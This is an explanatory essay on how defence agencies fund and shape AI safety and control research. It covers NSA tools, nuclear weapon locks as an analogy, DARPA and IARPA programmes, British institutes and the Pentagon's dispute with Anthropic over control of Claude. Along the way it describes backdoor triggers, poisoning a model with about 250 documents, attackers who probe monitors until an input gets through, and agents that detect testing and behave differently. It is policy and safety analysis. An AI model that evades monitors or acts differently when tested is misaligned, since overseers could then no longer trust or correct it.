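In its answers to common questions, the NSA says it chose Linux for its growing success and open development, which would bring the widest possible review. It also says that it did no work to raise the assurance of Linux or look for existing flaws, and that SELinux is "very unlikely by itself to meet any interesting definition of secure system". SELinux offered much weaker evidence of security than an A1 system, but it ended up on a vast number of machines.

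People had good reason to be wary of software from the NSA, particularly after the Dual EC affair. But anyone could read the SELinux code, and SELinux can only block actions that Linux would otherwise allow, not permit actions that Linux forbids. A hostile author could still have hidden a bug in the code, but SELinux had no equivalent of Dual EC's unexplained constants.

### Ghidra

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from the machine code a computer runs, without the source code its programmers wrote. Ghidra, the NSA's tool for this, translates machine code for many kinds of processor into a common form that is easier to analyse. Defenders use it to study malicious software, but attackers can also use it to look for flaws in legitimate software.

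The NSA first moved Ghidra from classified use to less restricted work by military analysts and contractors, according to CyberScoop's *NSA puts 'Ghidra,' its reverse-engineering tool for malware*. The agency released the tool to everyone in March 2019, and a month later NSA's *Attention Ghidra Users* (2019) announced the release of the full source code.

The NSA (2019) gave recruitment as one motive for sharing the tool, since new employees who already knew it would be useful sooner. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, told CyberScoop that he had seen students in hacking contests using pirated software because genuine tools could be expensive. He also expected outsiders to build extensions and wanted the public to know more about the agency's defensive work.

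The NSA (2023) counted more than a million downloads of Ghidra in four years and had adopted some improvements from outsiders. It gave no recruitment figures, so it is hard to tell whether the release helped the agency recruit. However, the NSA gave up little by releasing the tool. Joyce pointed out that other reverse-engineering tools existed and that Ghidra was no "game-changer". The agency could also publish it without revealing what its analysts had discovered with it.

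### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents the use of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right number. It is a control technology, much like an AI sandbox, because it limits what people can do with a dangerous system without making the system less powerful.

In late 1960, members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found that the United States had only token custody of some of its nuclear weapons there. At a secret hearing in 1962, Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, recalled that the visitors had worried about sabotage, unstable governments and a "Colonel's Revolt". Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who was advising them, suggested an electronic lock under American control. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there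 were plans to fit such locks, known as permissive action links (PALs).

Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a memo from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

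- stopping a single psychotic person from firing a weapon
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought that the available locks would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter unauthorised use by troops. Stopping a determined thief would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with the lock. He put the cost of equipping every weapon in the European theatre at $23.4 million and expected the work to finish in August 1964.

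Later permissive action links (PALs) take codes of six or twelve digits, according to Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). A six-digit code has only a million possible values, which EFF's DES-cracking machine could have tried in about 11 microseconds. A thief cannot try every code on a PAL, because the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong ones.

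General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that PALs had their uses but that a hurried device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". If a nuclear strike destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, the troops might not receive the code. The worry was realistic, since the committee had found one base that depended on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Wiesner answered that in an emergency the American custodian in the field could hold the code. This would restore readiness but remove much of the protection just when troops were under the most pressure.

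Some officers also resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them. Bellovin writes that the generals eventually accepted PALs because the locks let them place weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also encouraged the military to put weapons in more dangerous places. AI control tools could have a similar effect if better monitoring leads commanders to give AI systems riskier jobs.

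Installation took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. Bellovin reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey were still unprotected in 1974, and that the launch code for missiles based in the United States was 00000000. The Air Force has denied using that code. If Bellovin is right about the code, the military had installed a control and then made it useless in practice.

### Should a rival have them too?

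An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States, so American officials had good reason to want permissive action links on Soviet weapons. They described the idea of these devices publicly in the 1960s. Bellovin says that the United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but that the Soviets declined and continued to rely on "people watching people who watched still other people". The military, the KGB and a political officer shared control.

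Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes a 1982 visit to China's nuclear test site by Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory who had left government service. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew, who had originally suggested such locks, thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

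The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak reason not to share permissive action links (PALs) with China. It forbids nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons or control of them, and from helping countries without them to build any, but China already counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Officials may have been more worried about revealing how American warheads worked, since a PAL has to interrupt an essential part of the firing process.

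Sharing this technology with Pakistan was legally more difficult, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to help secure Pakistan's arsenal, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review (2007). Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) noted that the Bush administration debated including permissive action links (PALs), which lock weapons against unauthorised use, but decided against it. AFP, summarising the same *New York Times* report, cited legal restrictions and Pakistani suspicion that an American lock might contain a "kill switch", similar to a backdoor in software. The United States would have had trouble disproving this without revealing the design.

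*Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, tries to explain why some of these efforts succeeded and others failed. It compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, post-Soviet Russia, China and Pakistan. The United States wanted to prevent accidents and unauthorised use in all four countries, so this interest alone cannot explain why it shared technology with the Soviet Union and Russia but held back with China and Pakistan.

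Ding's explanation depends on the technology's complexity. An early PAL was simple enough to share as an idea, because Soviet engineers who knew the principle could design their own. Sharing more complex systems requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pass on by working together. Engineers then have to discuss details close to the weapon's design, and each side may fear espionage or sabotage. Ding argues that such transfers depend on trust that scientists have built through earlier cooperation. American and Russian weapons laboratories developed close ties in the 1990s. American contacts with China's laboratories were more fragile and broke down amid accusations of spying, and Pakistan had no comparable relationship.

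There are only four cases, all with the same supplier, and other differences between them could explain the results. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and receiving American aid, which probably made it more willing to cooperate. Scientific ties may also partly result from good relations, since governments decide which scientists may visit. According to Hecker, officials rejected the request in Agnew's case on legal grounds, so technical complexity may not have mattered much. Bellovin's story is compatible with Ding's if the Soviets used the American idea but did not want American equipment. However, it also suggests that an offer does not guarantee adoption.

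### Do AI control tools qualify?

In each successful case, the owner expected to benefit from other people using the technology. For AI control tools, the closest parallel is SELinux. Armed forces increasingly buy commercial AI models, so they benefit if the developers of those models have better sandboxes and monitors. DARPA funded open-source defences against deceptive inputs, which fit this pattern. Free tools could also train future recruits, as the NSA hoped Ghidra would. Tor's reason for openness hardly applies, because a monitor does not need many outside users to hide its purpose.

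Sharing was also easier when a rival could study the design without defeating it or gaining much military power. Tor relies on secret keys, and a PAL on a secret code. AI control tools vary more, and these are rough judgements:

| Tool | Still works if opponents know the design? | Could it strengthen a rival's AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Yes, if well built | Slightly |
| Provenance records | Yes, if signing keys stay secret | Slightly |
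| Monitors | Partly | Somewhat, by making riskier uses practical |
| Misuse classifiers | Partly | Slightly |
| Interpretability methods | Mostly | Possibly a great deal |
| Robustness training | Mostly | Yes, including in weapons |

Monitors and misuse classifiers are hard to share openly because many of them are trained models, and an attacker with a copy can keep trying new inputs until one gets through. An agency might therefore publish its method but keep its own trained version private. Publishing the method also creates a risk that doesn't arise with locks on nuclear warheads, because a language model might learn how a monitor works from published research in its training data.

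RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL comparison to AI. It argues that the United States might make itself safer by making Chinese AI safer, but that technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable. It therefore suggests that cooperating on risk-management procedures or incident reporting may be safer than cooperating on the technology itself. That caution makes sense for robustness training and some interpretability work, but it seems excessive for a basic sandbox, which reveals little about how to build a better model.

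Recipients would also have to trust the tools. A foreign ministry would have reason to fear an American monitor on its AI system, much as Pakistan feared American locks for its nuclear weapons. Publishing the source code would help recipients trust a sandbox, but it would help less with a monitor that is itself a neural network, because someone could hide a backdoor in the network's millions or billions of numerical settings, which reading the code would not reveal.

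If Ding is right, countries could share simple AI control tools as papers or downloads, but fitting a sophisticated monitor to a rival's best model would require engineers from both countries to work together. Such working relationships take years to build, and the nuclear ones have weakened. In July 2026, American and Chinese experts met near Beijing at a nuclear security centre their governments had opened together ten years earlier. NTI (2026), a non-profit that helped organise the meeting, said strategic competition had derailed official cooperation on nuclear security.

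## What AI safety research do defence agencies pay for?

DARPA and IARPA have paid for some AI safety research since 2017. Their early programmes each addressed one problem: explaining an AI system's decisions, protecting it from deceptive inputs, or finding hidden triggers in it. AI Forge, which DARPA opened to universities in June 2026, covers much more and involves the companies that build the most advanced models.

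### The first programmes

Most modern AI systems learn from examples instead of following programmed rules, so even their makers often cannot explain a particular decision. DARPA devised its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), some of whom managed the programme. Eleven teams built systems that could explain their decisions, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation. DARPA based its test problems on two military jobs: picking out events of interest for an intelligence analyst, and choosing actions for an autonomous system on a simulated mission.

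In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha described DARPA's goal as AI whose decisions users could understand and "appropriately" trust, which includes knowing when to doubt the system. In the programme's experiments, people generally preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. DARPA released software from the programme as an open-source toolkit.

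In 2019 DARPA turned to deliberate attacks with Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD, which produced the open-source tools that Turek described. An attacker can make an image classifier misread a street sign by slightly altering the digital picture or by putting stickers on the sign itself. A promising defence at the time was adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on the most damaging inputs an attacker could produce. The developer looks for the settings *θ* that minimise the average, over all the training examples, of

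max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), taken over every change *δ* no larger than *ε*

Here *x* is an input such as a photograph, *y* is the right answer, *δ* is the attacker's change and *L* measures the model's error. The developer finds the worst change within the size limit *ε*, then adjusts the model so that even this change causes little error.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), pointed out that such training was slow and protected only against changes measured in one way. If the training limits how much each pixel can change, for instance, the model may resist faint noise across the whole picture but not a bright sticker in one corner. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that worked against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests. It planned four years of work on still images, sound and video, against attackers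 who knew everything about the model, could only send it inputs, or knew almost nothing.

Under GARD's rules, a team that built defences could not also run the evaluation, and researchers had to work with attacks that were already public rather than invent new ones.

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which also began in 2019, dealt with backdoors in AI models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that an attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker could add pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them to a model's training data and label them as speed-limit signs. The trained model would still recognise normal stop signs, so it would pass ordinary tests, but it would mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed-limit sign.

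Testers don't know what a trigger looks like, so they are unlikely to find one by trying random inputs. TrojAI researchers took two main approaches. One looked for statistical traces that the poisoned training left in the model's numerical settings. The other searched for a small change that pushed many different inputs towards the same wrong answer. NIST trained large collections of models, hid triggers in some of them, and scored each team's detector on models the team had not seen. It published the scores on a leaderboard and released many of the models. Detectors tended to do well on familiar kinds of model and trigger but worse on unfamiliar ones. This is a serious limitation because a real attacker can choose something new.

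### From open defences to secret attacks

DARPA's next robustness programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), took nearly the opposite approach from GARD. It began with a call for proposals in March 2025. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had shown attacks on AI in simulations and controlled experiments but never in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield were "largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who managed the programme, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that he was particularly interested in how an enemy might combine several kinds of attack.

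SABER is a 24-month programme to create a red team for military AI. The team attacks the kinds of autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. It runs a series of exercises, each lasting at least a week, with varying amounts of inside knowledge about the target.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out the programme's terms. SABER is classified Secret, and everyone in the exercises needs at least a Secret clearance. DARPA must approve any publication in advance. Large language models are out of scope, and so is making the target systems more robust, although the red team will give the defenders feedback. When a prospective bidder asked whether DARPA wanted defences as well as attacks, it replied that it was "not interested in defense". It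 said that ways of attacking an enemy's AI-guided drones were "certainly within scope".

Secrecy is easier to justify for SABER than it was for the design rules of DES, because a list of working attacks on a particular drone would greatly help an enemy but be of little use to most civilians. But the test vehicles carry cameras and laser sensors, as many self-driving cars do, so the two probably share some weaknesses. If so, carmakers will learn about them only when DARPA allows it or somebody else discovers them, much as cipher designers had to wait for Biham and Shamir.

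DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme deals with generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) invited proposals for technology to assess these systems and guarantee their performance. Mathematicians and computer scientists work on the theory while other teams test it on real models, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*.

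Ordinary testing already gives a limited guarantee. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.3 percent after 1,000 tests. This holds only if the model's real work resembles the tests, and an enemy will look for situations that the testers left out. DARPA's *AIQ Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes the gap as a lack of insight into when and why a model's capabilities appear. A theory that explained this would be at least as useful to a hospital as to an army, but nobody knows whether one exists for systems as complicated as language models.

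The publicly known contracts are small. In December 2025 the software company Kitware announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* that DARPA would pay it $3.7 million to develop AIQ's evaluation framework and run the tests. DARPA also awarded $1.8 million for research on benchmarks for the accuracy and robustness of language models, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*.

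### AI Forge

AI Forge originated in the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme of July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme to "advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA has two civilian partners, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. Civilian advocates had made a similar proposal before the plan came out. In *Emerging Technology*, the Federation of American Scientists urged the White House science office and the NSF to make AI assurance and security a research priority.

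In January 2026 the programme held a workshop for eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges, which DARPA published that June. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the resulting research agenda, has five in each of three areas:

| Area | Challenge, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions |
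| | Trace failures that appear only after many steps, without seeing inside the model |
| | Automate explanations without producing fluent but false ones |
| | Explain an agent's goals, plans, use of tools and memory |
| | Evaluate scientific work by AI systems that surpass human experts |
| Control | Build models that know when they are uncertain and ask for help |
| | Record where every part of an AI system came from |
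| | Build secure sandboxes for agents |
| | Correct an agent's behaviour while it is working |
| | Design tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use |
| Robustness | Withstand poisoned training data |
| | Defend against attackers who adapt, including other AI systems |
| | Keep groups of agents working when an enemy controls some of them |
| | Protect systems that keep learning while in use |
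| | Measure robustness well enough to support certification |

Here, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that private industry neglects these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial application. This is convincing for an agent that handles several classification levels, since few civilian customers need one. It is much less convincing for interpretability, since several leading companies already have their own teams working on it, or for sandboxes, since any business that gives an agent access to its files will want one. In those two areas, DARPA is mostly adding to work that would have happened anyway.

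DARPA argues that universities and companies each lack something. Companies have the largest models and the computers to run them, while academics often have neither and so study smaller models. AI Forge is meant to give university teams access to both. For an interpretability research group, that access could be worth more than the grant.

In June 2026 DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked US universities to describe what they could offer. It expected to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to 12 months and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. They are weaker evidence than that, because a response was at most eight pages long and kept a university under consideration for funding.

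Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition, and a governing council chooses the winners. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, gives the rules for the first round. Each university could enter one proposal, addressing one challenge, with a budget of up to $1.5 million including overheads but not computing. Project leaders had to be US citizens or permanent residents. Foreign researchers, including permanent residents, needed individual approval to take part, which is awkward in a field where a large share of graduate students at American universities come from abroad.

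In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners by late November. Each project has a year, so the first results are unlikely before late 2027. A year is also very short for some of the challenges. The first is to develop a broadly applicable causal science of model behaviour, which specialists have been pursuing for much longer.

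AI Forge is far more open than SABER. Under its rules, projects count as fundamental research, which US policy normally leaves free of publication restrictions, and teams are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licences. Still, DARPA asked every university whether it could support classified research. The question may have been routine, but it leaves open the possibility that successful projects will continue as classified work.

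The companies could also influence the tests that their own products will later have to pass. They helped to choose the challenges, and DARPA reserved the right to show their representatives the universities' responses. DARPA tells them that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. GARD barred any team from both building defences and running the evaluation, to prevent this sort of conflict of interest.

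### What the military asked for

Redwood Research, a non-profit, popularised the term "AI control" in 2023 for safeguards that still work if a model is trying to defeat them. DARPA defines it more broadly, as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". That definition would also suit a hospital, but it leaves out whose intent the system should execute and whether that intent ought to be carried out. None of the 15 challenges is about getting a model to refuse a harmful request from an authorised user, although commercial developers spend a good deal of effort on this. The omission makes sense for a customer whose authorised users plan attacks, but it means that the agenda covers only part of what civilians mean by AI safety.

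The sandbox challenge revives the problem that the Air Force took to the Anderson panel. DARPA wants an agent to work across several classification levels without leaking data between them. An agent that reads a Secret flight plan and then updates an Unclassified cargo list could give away the plan in a paraphrase, which a search for copied text would miss. Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing to a lower classification level would prevent this only by keeping the agent from updating the list at all, which would make it useless for work that spans levels.

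A good solution would have civilian uses. A law firm's agent must not carry one client's secrets into another client's documents, and a hospital's agent must keep patients' records apart. In this case, defence agencies could pay for something that many other people need, even though the military requirement looks very specialised.

Speed matters throughout the agenda because DARPA assumes that military AI will act faster than people can supervise it. The agency wants ways to correct an agent while it is working "without degrading mission performance". It suggests, among other things, having someone approve only the high-stakes actions in advance and check the rest afterwards or by sampling. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and each check lasts 20 seconds, checking them all takes about 11 hours, while checking the riskiest 1 percent takes less than seven minutes.

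Commercial customers also dislike delays, so this demand is not purely military. But something has to decide which actions are risky, and an agent could do serious harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. By the time anyone reviewed them, it might be too late to undo the damage. Slowing the agent down is sometimes the safest response, but a researcher who proposed it would be arguing against the terms of the challenge.

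DARPA has already decided that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to deal with the security problems. Developers usually train a model, test it and then leave its settings alone until the next version. A system that learns continually changes its own settings as new data comes in, so it can adapt to an enemy's new tactics within hours instead of waiting for an update. However, an enemy can also feed it misleading data and gradually corrupt it.

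This is a large assumption to build into a research agenda. A test result applies to the model that the evaluators tested, and a model that keeps learning may be quite different a month later. The Orange Book's evaluators had trouble keeping up with vendors who released a new version every year or so, and with continual learning there could be a new version every minute. Research could help settle whether armed forces should accept models that keep learning, but DARPA is asking only how to make them safer.

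### Concerns shared with civilian researchers

Much of the agenda would be familiar to people who work on AI safety outside government. DARPA worries about goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but fails in a new situation. It wants red teams to look for deception and for goal drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the goal people set. It notes that capable agents may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which would make good results meaningless. The sandbox challenge starts from the premise that the agent inside may not be trustworthy, which is very close to Redwood's idea of control.

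DARPA also returns to a weakness in XAI's original goal. An explanation in fluent English may not give the real reasons for a system's output, and people will trust the system too much as a result. DARPA therefore wants tools that continuously check automated explanations against the model's behaviour.

The companies at the workshop may have influenced these shared concerns, but the military has good reason to hold them anyway, since an officer who relies on an agent has as much to lose from its deception as anyone else. Some safety researchers have welcomed the programme for this reason. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many of them discuss their work, calls it "a crucial step" towards government and military use of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

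DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and it has already changed them substantially. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* showed the agenda for the second round in late November 2026. There are now nine challenges in four areas. The new area is AI assurance, which includes keeping the evidence for a system's safety up to date as conditions change. Continual learning, data poisoning and provenance no longer have separate headings. One of the three control challenges is to control AI systems that do research and run experiments by themselves, a risk that was only part of the sandbox challenge six months earlier.

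The quick revision is a strength in a fast-moving field, but it may cause problems for academics. A doctoral student who chose a topic to suit the first round could find that the second no longer included it.

### A research priority without a budget

In June 2026, the month DARPA published the first agenda, the President gave the other national security agencies a similar instruction. Section 5(d) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to prioritise research on technologies that enable "AI reliability, robustness, steerability, and controllability". The memorandum, which also covers how agencies buy and use AI, defines each term. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability is the ability to shape its internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives".

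Monitors and sandboxes help with controllability, and steerability benefits from training methods and interpretability tools that let a developer change a model's internals. Neither definition depends on what the objectives are. But the section also says the research should serve "mission requirements, including constitutional protections", so an agency could cite it to fund, for example, a tool that stops an intelligence agent from searching Americans' records without authority.

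Officials who already want to do this research can cite the order when they ask for money, but the order itself provides none. Section 5(d) makes new capabilities depend on the funds Congress approves and sets no deadline, although the surrounding sections give agencies 120 days to produce strategies and test methods.

### Britain's two institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the civilian science and technology department rather than a defence agency. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests advanced models, works with the intelligence agencies on security risks and funds outside research. It has also released open-source software with Redwood for experiments on AI control.

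Its largest research fund, the Alignment Project, started in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. It offered grants of up to £1 million for work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. This work overlaps heavily with AI Forge's, but the project did not have to present every problem as military.

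The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research has closer ties to defence. The government announced it at a NATO cyber conference in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million in funding. Its partners include GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Ministry's science laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. It studies how hostile states might attack AI systems or use AI in cyberattacks, and how to defend against both.

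British work has also helped shape the problems that DARPA wants to solve. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute, the Turing Institute and Anthropic reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Developers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. DARPA's challenge on training data is based on the newer view that a small and constant number of files may be enough. The British institute and its partners had published their result openly, so companies that will never sell to a defence ministry can also use it.

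### How the sums compare

No government publishes a total for defence spending on AI safety research, and the available figures cover different things. They do at least give a sense of scale:

| Source of money | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's AI Next campaign, from 2018 | More than $2 billion | All kinds of AI research for national security |
| AI Quantified, contract with Kitware | $3.7 million | Evaluation framework and testing |
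| AI Forge, first round | Up to $1.5 million per project | One university team for a year, without computing |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million (about $10 million) | Initial government funding |
| Alignment Project | £15 million (about $20 million) | Research grants, as of its launch |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call for proposals | About $40 million | Technical AI safety research |
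| OpenAI, 2023 grants programme | $10 million | Outside research on aligning very capable AI |

The first figure comes from DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, which does not separate safety research from other spending. Most of the money probably went on making AI more useful to the military.

If DARPA made ten AI Forge awards a year at the first round's limit, it would spend $15 million. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, planned to give away more than twice that through a single funding call over about five months. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety, but one with 100 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year including computing, would spend $100 million. These numbers are assumed but plausible for the largest developers. A company's own researchers can also work on its newest models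 without applying to anyone.

In cryptography and computer security, defence agencies often led because few others were paying. With AI control tools, they are joining a field that civilians already fund, and their grants alone are probably too small to redirect it. DARPA seems to recognise this, as it describes the programme's purpose as making hard problems less risky to work on so that AI companies will invest in them. It hopes this will steer the wider AI community towards national security needs.

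The companies will have more reason to follow if the agencies that helped choose the challenges also buy the results. The military did this with early microchips but mostly failed to do it with A1 computers.

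## Who controls an AI system once the military has bought it?

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over what a customer may do with a model after delivery, and by March 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and ordered its staff to remove Claude from all military systems.

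### Three meanings of control

By "control", safety researchers usually mean people's ability to direct a model, watch what it does and stop it when it goes wrong. Military buyers also want control over the product, so that they can keep it running, inspect it and decide when it changes without asking the supplier. A supplier may want control over how its customers use the model, and it can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or run filters that block them.

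A contract that gives one party more control often takes some from another. A company that runs a model in its own data centre, behind its own filter, can cut off a malfunctioning agent or an abusive user within seconds, but it can cut off a lawful military operation just as fast. If the company hands over a copy to run on the military's closed network, it can't switch the copy off or see what people do with it. If that copy never changes, the buyer avoids unwelcome updates but also gets no repairs.

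The makers of early microchips had no such power, because they had no further say once a chip was inside a missile. They could still stop deliveries, but the military's second-source rule dealt with that danger.

### What Anthropic could see and do

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes US defence and intelligence agencies' use of Anthropic's Claude, which began in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department's counterintelligence agency had cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

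The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov had a much weaker second layer. Its monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

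Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter a deployed model, or shut one down. A Claude model does not change after delivery, so updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one, which the department and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

Anthropic's remaining control was its usage policy, which was looser than the one for commercial customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called it "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had violated the policy, Anthropic would probably have found out from press reports.

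### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's policy forbids it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

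Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He thought Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The first objection is mainly about gaps in the law and the second about engineering, so a better model might remove only the second.

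On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the company's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was too dangerous to use but also that the government needed it.

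Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

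Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, then wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. In the memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits.

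Michael also worried about a remark an Anthropic executive had made to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, cites media reports that the contractor was the software company Palantir and the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. A commander could still reasonably worry on hearing that a supplier had asked questions about a secret raid.

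On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here", he wrote.

### What NSPM-11 requires

Anthropic sued on 9 March. While the cases were before the courts, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, which told agencies to prioritise research on steerability and controllability. Both terms cover people's control over the model, but their definitions do not specify who should monitor a system and take corrective action. A supplier's engineers could do this just as well as a soldier could.

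The rest of the memorandum is clearer. The White House defines the chain of command as a succession of designated individuals who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective, which does not include suppliers. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or "materially modify [it] without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

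This rule covers what a company is able to do, whatever it intends. A promise never to switch off a model would not satisfy the rule if the company could still do so. Agencies may use "contractual clauses or other means", but a clause can only forbid a company to use a capability. Removing the capability usually takes a technical change, such as running the model on the government's own computers.

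The sentence is also ambiguous in a way that matters for safety, because the words about government approval could apply only to modifying a system or to the whole list. Under the first reading, a company is never allowed to have the power to block a system's use, even when the agency wants it to. Under the second, an agency could approve a filter that the supplier runs. The second reading makes more sense, since an agency might well want its supplier to be able to stop a malfunctioning AI agent, but a cautious contracting officer could choose the first.

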